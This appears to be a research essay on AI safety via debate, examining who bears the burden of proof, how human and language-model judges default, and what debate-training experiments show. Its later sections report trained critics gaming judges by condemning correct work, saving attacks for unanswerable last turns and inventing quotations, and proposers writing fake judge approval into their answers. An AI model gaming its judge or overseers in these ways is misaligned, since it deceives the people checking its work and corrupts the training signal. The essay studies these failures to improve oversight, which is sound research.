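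An honest proposer can overcome this burden only with an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number, ρ. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the main claim wrong must be at most ρ × ε. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 20%, even if the errors tend to occur together. In a ten-step proof where every step must hold, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to a 50% chance that the proof fails.

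Their main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a proposer who knows the right answers, and can split the claim stably at every level, can secure a minimum average reward against any critic, however powerful. Soundness means that for every proposer there is a critic who can hold the average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. With ρ at 4 and an argument two levels deep, the minimum is 1/64, or about 0.0156. A proposer who is right 80% of the time would get at most about 0.0125, so honesty brings a higher reward. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest proposer gains nothing by offering an unstable argument.

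In the soundness part of the theorem, the critic needs more computation than the proposer, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so the result is useful only when that number is small. The original 2025 version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and fixed.

The guarantee applies to averages over many questions. That may be enough for training, but it doesn't ensure the right verdict on any one request for 10 units. The guarantee also depends on the debaters knowing roughly the same things. When a commenter asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't, Irving replied that the method works only if the critic knows what the proposer knows. That condition would fail if the proposer had an unpublished pilot result.

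### Losing because an argument is too fragile

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a protocol that tests for fragility directly. The proposer splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim by a weighted lottery, and the debate continues on that one until the judge can check what is left.

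Suppose the proposer says that two thirds of published papers support a claim, when no majority does. At least a quarter of the supposedly favourable papers must then be wrong or misdescribed, so a critic who picks one of them at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one. If the proposer had instead said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, but under these rules can win by pointing out that the argument is fragile.

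The limit on sensitivity is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. If ρ is 4 and the argument is two levels deep, a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/16, and fifty debates catch it at least 96% of the time. The proposer therefore has the burden of producing a sturdy argument, but after that the default favors the proposer, who wins any debate in which the judge finds nothing wrong with the piece that the critic drew. Most of the protection against false claims therefore comes from repeating the debate.

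Li and colleagues' protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate by making honesty the best strategy on each individual question, not just on average, and whatever the opponent does. They proved that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs about as many questions as theirs. Better rules therefore can't solve the problem of fragile arguments unless they use human judgement in some other way.

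Whether the funding request passes depends heavily on what the proposer sets out to prove. If the proposer argues that the direction will work because all five steps of the plan will succeed, the argument has a sensitivity of 5, and the proposer loses if the limit is 4. The proposer could instead claim only that the chance of success is above one in ten, and offer nine pieces of evidence, any five of which would be enough. At least five of the nine would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so the sensitivity is 9/5, or 1.8, and the request passes easily.

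Whether any five arguments would be enough depends on how independent they are. Nine arguments drawn from the same few past projects may amount to one. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell when this has happened. Pfau raised a related worry about research advice, such as which experiment to run next, where it's unclear what independent evidence would look like.

A rule against fragile arguments would also tend to reject directions that only just deserve funding. If the threshold is a 10% chance of success, a direction with an 11% chance deserves the money, but a small change in almost any part of the argument would reverse that conclusion.

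Both protocols end with a judge ruling on a claim small enough to check. If the last claim is that a method will still work on systems nobody has built, the judge can only guess, and the rewards depend on that guess. Irving accepts that systematic bias in human judgement is a big issue for debate. He gives automated safety research as a particular case, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

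### Accepting, rejecting and choosing between answers

The simpler proposer-critic format has no such mechanism, so the default depends on the judge's instructions. "Accept unless the critic shows a serious flaw" puts the burden on the critic, and "accept only if you are convinced" puts it on the proposer. Kenton and colleagues reward debaters by their share of several votes, so a four-four split needs no tie rule. But the judge's assumptions still determine how many votes a proposal gets when nobody has evidence.

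The order of speeches also matters. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former competitive debater, contrasts a recent proposer-critic protocol with American policy debate. A critic that speaks last can save its best objection for its final turn, when the proposer can't reply. In policy debate, the team proposing a change has the burden of proof but also speaks last, and neither team may introduce new arguments in its closing speeches. A proposer that has the burden of proof but no right of reply is worse off than that team. In the funding case, a critic could say in its last turn that a similar pilot had failed, and the proposer couldn't reply that the pilot tested something else.

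A researcher who works on AI debate suggested some remedies in the comments. One is to bar the critic from raising anything late that it could have raised earlier. Another comes from Barnes and Christiano, who let a debater give up a little of its score to continue the debate on a point of its choice. If neither debater is willing to do this, the debate ends. A proposer could use this rule to answer a misleading last objection. Losing score each time also discourages a debater from raising the same point repeatedly.

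When the judge chooses between two answers, neither side has a built-in advantage. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version of debate in which a human judge answers a two-choice question. If the choices are "fund" and "refuse", and each debater defends one, then "nobody has shown that this works" is only part of a case for refusing. But the judge may still find the two cases equally good, so someone has to decide how to settle ties. Tossing a coin would be neutral, while refusing whenever the judge is unsure would bring back the presumption against the proposal.

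The two answers can also be probabilities, which causes a different problem. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one who says 98%. Similarly, if an honest debater gives the research direction a 20% chance, a critic who says 1% will look better in the four cases out of five where it fails. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by how much the evidence favours one answer over the other, and train them to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins. Under such a rule, the critic's rare large losses outweigh its frequent small gains. For a ten-year forecast, though, debaters need their rewards long before the outcome is known, so the judge's opinion has to be used instead.

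### Should the judge vote for what it believes?

There is a good argument that the obvious instruction to judges, to vote for whichever side seems more likely to be right, trains debaters badly. Suppose the debaters must add a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. A good debater would split the total into two smaller totals, as Alice did with the count of primes, and let the opponent attack either one. Early in training, both debaters make many mistakes, so the judge has no reason to believe either smaller total. Catching one debater in a false sum doesn't show that the other has the right total. A judge who follows the instruction will therefore seldom reward splitting the total, which is the method the debaters need to learn.

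The problem is different late in training if the debater who speaks first can choose the answer. By then, that debater nearly always picks the correct answer, and the judge comes to expect this, which effectively creates a presumption in the first speaker's favour. The first speaker then has no reason to split the total into parts, since every extra statement gives the opponent something to attack. The judge would still vote correctly, even though the debater had stopped justifying its answers.

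Assigning the sides at random removes the first speaker's advantage, because the judge can no longer tell in advance who is likely to be right. It doesn't stop debaters from holding back claims until the opponent has little time to respond. To discourage this, the judge can give more weight to a claim that the opponent had several rounds to attack and chose not to, and no extra weight to one made in the last turn. This rewards debaters for exposing their reasoning early, but it also returns part of the burden of proof to the objector and makes obfuscated arguments a threat again.

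The severity of the problem depends partly on the task. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the proposer improved at competition mathematics even though the judge only voted for or against each solution. But in mathematics, a critic can often point to a specific error that changes the judge's mind.

With the funding request, the judge may start at a probability of 0.2 that the research will work and hear nothing that should change it much. An honest judge will then vote the same way almost every time, whatever the debaters say, so the debaters can learn little about good argument from the votes. Training can then reinforce only behaviour that does change the vote, including behaviour that has no bearing on whether the research will work.

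## What defaults do human and AI judges bring with them?

When a protocol doesn't say who has the burden of proof, the judge relies on habit. Measuring that habit takes the judge's probability that a claim is true as well as the verdict, because a judge who often refuses to accept claims could have either a low prior or a high threshold. Researchers have collected both with courts, but most experiments on AI debate measure something narrower, such as how much a wrong belief or a rhetorical trick changes the verdict.

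### How sure people want to be

Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, gave Swiss judges and judicial clerks a case in which the plaintiff says he lent an old friend 20,000 francs and wants the money back. He has no contract or receipt, but the same sum reached the friend's account at the right time, and witnesses heard talk of a loan. The participants rated how likely the plaintiff's story was and said whether they would grant his claim. Swiss doctrine demands "full conviction", which commentators who give a number usually put above 90%. But participants who thought the story 63% likely were as likely to grant the claim as to refuse it. A sample of the German public had much the same threshold.

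Schweizer also asked the judges directly how convinced they needed to be, and they gave a high figure in line with the doctrine. When he calculated a threshold from how bad they said each kind of mistake would be, the result was no different from "more likely than not". The judges' stated standard was therefore a poor guide to how they ruled. A language model's description of its own standard could easily be a poor guide too.

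Common-law courts officially require only that a civil claim be "more likely than not", but Zamir and Ritov (2012), in *Loss aversion, omission bias, and the burden of proof in civil litigation*, conclude from experiments that the real threshold is most likely higher than 51%. Schweizer gives their estimate for Israeli trial lawyers as 70%. Zamir and Ritov think the likely cause is omission bias, the tendency to mind harm done by acting more than equal harm done by not acting. Judges with this bias would mind wrongly granting a claim, which takes money from somebody, more than wrongly dismissing one, which leaves the money where it was.

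Another possible cause is loss aversion. People typically dislike a loss about 2.25 times as much as they like an equal gain. If a wrong award counts as a loss to the defendant and a wrong dismissal only as a missed gain for the plaintiff, the cost formula gives a threshold of 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69, close to the 70% estimate. The evidence is mixed. Zamir and Ritov compared an ordinary claim with one in which the plaintiff wanted only a declaration that he owed nothing, so granting it would not change anything. The threshold was about the same. But Schweizer measured each participant's loss aversion with coin-toss bets and found that the more loss-averse participants wanted more proof.

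The same attitude would matter a good deal in the funding case. A judge who weights the 10 units at 2.25 times their value treats a wrong grant as costing 22.5, while a wrong refusal still forgoes 90. The threshold for funding doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, which equals the judge's prior, so the tie rule decides the request. Zamir and Ritov argue that loss aversion gives courts some reason to favour defendants, because people suffer more from a loss than from a forgone gain. That reason is weak for a funder who has set money aside for risky research.

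A written standard doesn't remove these differences, because people interpret the same words differently. Most judges in a study by Simon and Mahan took the civil standard to mean a probability slightly above 50%. *The jury and the risk of nonpersuasion*, which discusses that study, warns that disagreement between judges and jurors on this point could be a very serious defect in the system.

These studies come closest to measuring a burden of proof in people, since a threshold above one half means the plaintiff must supply extra evidence. *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* (Zamir, Harlev and Ritov) reports that people are reluctant to hold someone liable on circumstantial evidence alone, even when it is more reliable than direct evidence. This related bias isn't a presumption, but it would hurt a proposer whose best evidence is the success rate of similar research.

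### Can a debate correct a wrong belief?

The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early experiment, began each debate with no strong opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who did have one. They collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One was supersonic flight, where somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find it easier to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. About half the participants had the right general belief about their topic and half had the wrong one.

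Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The group started at 41.3% accuracy, and with two options it would have risen to about 50% if its members had ignored their prior beliefs and guessed. Only about eight points of the gain are beyond what guessing would produce, and the percentages are based on only 92 people. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it had no similar room to improve by guessing.

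Participants who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than the others, though this too may be chance. Confidence after the debate was more informative. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

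Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy, 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Carro and colleagues calculated this by grouping judgments they already had and counting each group's vote. A plain majority vote did nearly as well, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, so most of the benefit came from pooling judges, which makes juries a possible remedy for a bad default. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

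This experiment measured the judges' priors but not their presumptions, because they chose between two rival statements and neither would have won if both debaters had stayed silent. The topics also had known answers, so the debater on the right side had far more facts to cite than a proposer defending a ten-year research plan would have.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

Rhetoric can change a verdict even when the facts stay the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known human tendency to give early information too much weight, to be impressed by length or jargon, or to overlook fallacies. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by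 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Length had the largest estimate, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of that shift may have been justified. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so an average attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

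Speaking order seemed to matter more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. So they picked the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether or not that speaker was right. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the difference could come from the stories themselves. If the effect is real, it would help a proposer, who normally speaks first.

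These effects are not presumptions either, because a presumption protects a position however badly somebody defends it, whereas either side can use jargon or speak first. But in a close case, a shift of nine points could matter as much as the burden of proof.

### When people trust the source

People can also presume that a claim is true because they trust whoever made it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. On average, checking made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

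Participants' written explanations suggest that many became more confident because they hadn't found anything that contradicted the answer. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. This is the same default as in OpenAI's debate rules, where an argument stands until somebody finds a flaw.

Finding no flaw was weak evidence that an answer was correct, because these searches would often have missed one. Half the participants received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Participants who received the research questions did no better than the others.

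Trusting GPT-4 was still a sensible policy. It answered 75% of the questions correctly, while the two groups of participants finished at 73% and 74%, so someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have done at least as well. But a funder who accepted every proposal this way would waste a lot of money if only one research direction in five succeeds.

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study tended to favor the claim they were judging, whereas courts lean against a claim by default. A judge might resist an AI system's request for research money because it asks for a change, but also favor it because it comes from a source many people trust. Nobody in the study's main experiment argued against GPT-4's answer, though, and a critic would at least give the judge a reason to doubt it.

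### Beliefs written into a model's instructions

Carro and colleagues also used language models to judge their debates. The table compares people with six of these models before anyone told the models what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
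| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of the six models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of the models already answered most questions correctly, so the debates had few mistakes to correct. All six are well behind today's best models.

Carro and colleagues created mistaken judges by writing a false general belief into the models' standing instructions. With this belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement only 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. When the belief was true, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to correct, but its accuracy with the false belief still rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

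A model that sticks to a belief stated in its instructions may just be following them, so this result is weak evidence that language models are hard to persuade. It matters more to people who write a judge's instructions, because a single stated belief influenced the verdict far more than six speeches did. An instruction such as "be sceptical of unproven proposals" might be just as hard for a debater to overcome, although the experiment didn't test one.

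A lone adviser (consultancy) swayed Claude Sonnet 4 more than a debate did. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the model had the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had the false one. One possible reason is that a debate always includes a speaker who agrees with the judge, so the judge can keep its view and cite that speaker's arguments.

### Judges who take the critic's word

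The simplest way to find a model's default is to show it a proposal before anyone has argued for or against it. Elasky and colleagues did this using programming and logic problems with known answers. Judges from the Qwen and Gemini families accepted too many wrong answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right ones. Language models therefore have different defaults, and a developer who replaces one judge with another may shift the burden of proof without noticing.

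This result comes closest, among those on model judges here, to measuring a presumption. It still doesn't separate the judge's default from its ability, because a model that can't detect a bug will accept a faulty program whatever its standard of proof. It also doesn't show how the same judges would treat a claim that nobody can check.

Hearing only from the proposer made judges more likely to agree, whether or not the answer was right. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, adding a critic reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before.

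In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference to accuracy but changed how the judge worked. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had checked the answer for itself. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of these cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For a small Qwen model, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both models tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony when they should have tested it.

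In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) find that judges' recall, roughly the share of cases they classify correctly, was lower when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, recall was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. For a larger Qwen judge, the figures were 0.88 and 0.47. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, although they were instructed to solve the problem themselves.

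The larger Qwen judge's result is hard to explain, because in the transcript review it had checked nearly every answer it got right. It may check and then defer to the critic, or it may make the same mistakes as a critic from its own model family. Problems that a critic gets wrong are also harder on average, so recall would probably fall somewhat even if the judge ignored the critic.

A judge who defers to a critic would also accept an answer the critic endorsed, so deference differs from a presumption against proposals. But if the critic is rewarded only for votes against the proposal, as in Kenton and colleagues' format, a deferential judge makes the proposer disprove every objection.

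### Rating arguments that nobody can check

Claims about an untested research direction are more like philosophical claims than like programs or logic puzzles, which have right answers. The judge has only the arguments to go on. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if the answer can't be looked up and there is no agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Speculative claims differ in that people may eventually learn the answer, though too late for the judge to use it.

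Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects like AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1, considering how central its target was, how far it refuted that target, and whether it was correct and clear. They rated critiques rather than conclusions because they expected to agree more often about whether an objection works than about who is right. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on its strength. A judge can therefore assess an objection to a research plan without first deciding how likely the plan is to succeed.

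The scoring rules implicitly place the burden of proof on the critic. The rater is supposed to imagine being convinced by the text, then consider how much the critique should reduce that belief. For example, a critique that refutes a quarter of the position should reduce belief by a quarter. If the text is ambiguous, the rater should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

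A critique should generally score zero if its only objection is that the author "does not justify its claims" or that a policy might have unnamed downsides. An appeal to what most philosophers believe does not make a critique stronger. Under these rules, a critic who says only "Nobody has shown that this works" would get almost no credit. The critic would have to identify a particular claim in the proposal and explain why it is probably false.

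One rule favours the critic by giving a high score to a critique that finds a loophole in a proposed AI alignment technique, even if the loophole is obvious and easy to fix. This makes sense for rewarding critics who find real flaws, but it would be harsh as a rule for funding, because most early research plans have loopholes and a funder mainly wants to know whether the researchers can close them.

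Experts don't always agree on whether an objection adds anything. One text in the dataset argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. One critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts scored this critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and even after discussion they disagreed about how far the text had already taken this loss of choice into account. The same question arises when a critic objects that most research directions fail, because a proposer who claims only a one-in-five chance of success has already conceded that.

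### Why overrating critiques puts the burden on the defender

Language models can badly misjudge these critiques. One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts scored the critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, which went through the scoring criteria one at a time, gave it 0.9. The experts gave almost full marks to a better critique, which located the hidden "ought" in the second premise.

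*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* measured how common such mistakes are in Qwen 3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. Before any training, Qwen gave these critiques an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It gave 42 equally bad critiques by people an average of 0.62 and scored 10% of them at 0.9 or higher.

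In the funding case, mistakes of this size would decide the verdict. The judge starts with a belief of 0.2 and needs more than 0.10. If the judge applies each score as the dataset's rules suggest, a critique scored at 0.9 removes nine tenths of the judge's belief.

| Score the judge gives a worthless critique | Probability afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, the most the expert gave | 0.18 | Fund |
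| 0.62, Qwen's average for human critiques | 0.08 | Refuse |
| 0.72, Qwen's average for model critiques | 0.06 | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | Refuse |

Any score above 0.5 is enough for the request to be rejected. After a score of 0.9, the proposer loses without new evidence that is at least 5.4 times as likely if the direction works as if it fails. The judge has, without being instructed to, put the burden of proof on the proposer by giving a worthless objection the same weight as a real one.

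This is a bias in weighing critiques, not a presumption, because the same judge might accept the proposal if no critic spoke. But a critic always speaks in the proposer-critic format, so the bias has much the same effect as a presumption against the proposal. The effect is worse for speculative claims, because the proposer can answer a bad objection only with more argument, which the same judge must then weigh.

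A judge can also bring an expectation about how good critiques usually are. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model with little understanding will give nearly every critique about the same score, its guess at the average. They didn't want to measure this guess because it reflects little skill, but it matters a great deal for the burden of proof. The average critique in the dataset deserves a score a bit over 0.3. In the funding case, a judge that gives every critique 0.3 leaves the probability at 0.14 and funds the request, while one that gives every critique 0.6 reduces it to 0.08 and refuses.

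The 29% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary critiques, because Cooper and colleagues used language-model judges to choose which machine-written critiques to include and deliberately kept some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. But debate training selects critics in a similar way, because the judge rewards whichever objections persuade it.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* then describes fine-tuning Qwen on the expert scores to bring its own scores closer to the experts'. After training, it gave none of the 100 worthless critiques 0.9 or higher. Training also improved how well Qwen ranked critiques of the same text, so it did more than teach Qwen to score everything low. Across five divisions of the data, it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The improvement held when the experimenters reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't just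 memorised their wording.

The untrained model had a ranking error of 0.111. On one split of the data, training longer cut the error from 0.076 to 0.053. This took only a few hundred rated critiques, which suggests that the overrating is fairly easy to correct, at least before critics adapt to the new judge.

The trained judge still has a default, learned from the experts' scores. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, using rules that let a text stand until a critic gives a specific reason against it. A model trained on those ratings will tend to put the burden of proof on the critic, except perhaps when the critic has found an easily fixed loophole in a proposed method.

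## Do trained debaters learn to exploit the default?

Debate training rewards a critic whenever the judge votes against the proposal, so the critic will learn to repeat anything that makes rejection more likely. If the judge leans against unsupported claims, pointing out the lack of support ought to work. In experiments, critics have learned to get correct work rejected, but it is much less clear that they did it by exploiting the judge's default.

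### Why training should find the default

Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic has two ways to attack a proposal. It can search for a specific flaw, which raises the chance of rejection by 60 percentage points when it finds one. Or it can make the stock objection, "Nobody has shown that this works", which raises the chance by 10 points every time. In mathematics the critic might find a real flaw in one solution out of five, so searching gains 12 points on average and works better than the stock objection. In a ten-year research plan it might find one in twenty, so searching gains only 3 points and training will favour the stock objection.

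A stock objection should also be easier to learn, because it works on every proposal. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a fifth of the training problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that each problem needs its own mathematics, whereas a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions. A default fits that description well, since the judge applies it to every claim.

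Asking the judge several times doesn't remove the problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in a judge's answers, which a protocol can average out by asking often enough, from systematic error. Eight votes from one judge reduce the noise, but all eight share the same default.

In the funding case, a critic exploits the default only if it gets the judge to apply a threshold higher than 0.10 without changing the judge's belief. A critic can also win fairly by producing evidence that lowers the judge's belief below 0.10.

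### Critics who complained about the proof

Wells and colleagues came closest to observing a critic that exploits the default. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and the debaters' own base model in others. The proposer spoke first, and the two alternated for either two or four turns. For comparison, the team trained one proposer with no critic and another that was rewarded for answering correctly.

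Proposers became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, accuracy in both versions of debate fell between that of the run without a critic and that of the run with correct answers, as the team had predicted. With the stronger judge, the runs differed little, probably because that judge could already recognise a correct solution almost every time.

However, after the first 50 or so training steps of the four-turn run, the weak judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

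The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn everything. It called solutions incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof", in strong emotional language. In the four-turn version, it often agreed with the proposer in its first turn and then attacked in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The experimenters scored only the answers, and a solution can reach the right answer without proving every step. The critic's complaint about proof could therefore be true and still get a correct answer rejected. Similarly, "Nobody has shown that this works" can be true of a project that deserves funding and still get its funding request rejected.

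Wells and colleagues instead blame a reward that gives the critic no reason to be honest, and the critic's advantage in speaking last. They wonder whether they defined the judge's three possible verdicts well and whether changing them might reduce the hacking, but they had not tried changing them. Their published curves come from a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Proposers could keep improving while the judge turned against them because they learn from the difference between how often it accepts correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. If a harsh critic brings these rates down to 30% and 10%, the gap is still 20 percentage points, and the proposer can learn from it. If the rates fall to 2% and 1%, there is hardly any difference left to learn from. The same would happen with a judge who rejects nearly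 all speculative claims. The verdicts would become a poor basis for funding decisions long before that, because the judge would already be rejecting most of the correct claims.

### What happened when critics had to be brief

Kenton and colleagues got better behaviour from their judge. They used one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged, as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Working alone, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out test problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

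| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, which is the 45% mentioned earlier. The gain is small, and the published 99.9% probability that debate was really better is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

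The more important difference came after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell as training went on, while its reward kept rising; with a critic, accuracy levelled off. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient also held steady for much longer with a critic than without one. This coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesswork, and it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh.

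All this depended on keeping the critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The main experiment therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The team expects critics to hack the judge in this kind of training unless something restricts them.

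Word limits did not make the critics honest. Some of their objections correctly identified steps the proposer had skipped, but others were nitpicks, such as whether a question was about real or complex numbers. Nitpicks sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they hardly ever did.

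Training produced the same adversarial critic under two different sets of instructions. One called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The other told it never to suggest that a solution was correct, because it might have missed the mistake, and to point the judge to whatever most needed checking. When the experimenters told the proposer to give wrong answers, the reward trained it to ignore that instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

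Critics behaved worse when the judge was weaker. The team took away the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so it could seldom solve a problem itself. The critic then bluffed by making up quotations from the proposer's solution, claiming that the proposer had misread the question and putting its accusations in capitals. The judge often believed it. When the proposer was allowed to reply, its replies were also full of capitals and accusations, but they raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge achieved with one critique.

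### Two complaints about missing proof

In two of the sample debates that Kenton and colleagues published, a critic complains that a proof is missing, but only one of the complaints is justified. In the justified case, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic objected that the proposer had not shown this, and added that the quantity could not reach the bound because an equation that needed three real roots would then have only one. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with the critic and rejected the solution.

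In the other debate, the problem was to find every value of x that makes three logarithms consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The proposer gave 64 and 1/4, both correct. The critic said the solution "fails to prove" there are no others. But the proposer had reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which has at most two roots. The judge checked this as well and accepted the solution.

A judge that did the mathematics could tell a real gap from an invented one, even though the two complaints sounded alike. The team picked these debates as illustrations, so the debates can't show how often the judge was right. No judge could check a complaint about a ten-year forecast by doing the mathematics.

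Some of the judge's instructions favored the proposer and others favored the critic. They warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution, which should have made the judge slower to believe the critic. But they also put a burden on the proposer by telling the judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. The judge decided what counted as advanced, which gives a critic an obvious point to argue.

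In their post, Kenton and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about the burden this format places on proposers. The critic sees the solution before attacking it, so the proposer has to write one that will withstand any attack. They call the protocol conservative for that reason, and say that in one way the critic's advantage is debate working as intended. That is reasonable for mathematics, where a proposer who is right can usually write out more steps, but the proposer of an untested research direction can't do that.

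It isn't clear why this judge held up when the one in the earlier experiment didn't. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems, and think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. The length of the critiques may matter as much, since the Qwen critic could use up to 768 tokens per turn, which is several times longer than 150 words.

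### Without a critic, the errors run towards acceptance

When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer with no critic, the same judge began accepting too many solutions. The proposer learned to write the judge's approval into its solutions, along with remarks from an imaginary critic who found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one example, it gave the wrong answer of 128 to a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters and repeated several times that the logic was clean, and the judge accepted it. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

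Judges can be lenient before anyone trains against them. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Two thirds of all their errors were accepting an unfinished task as finished, and the share was at least 48% for every judge. A few models, including GPT-5.2, were strict and rejected more completed work.

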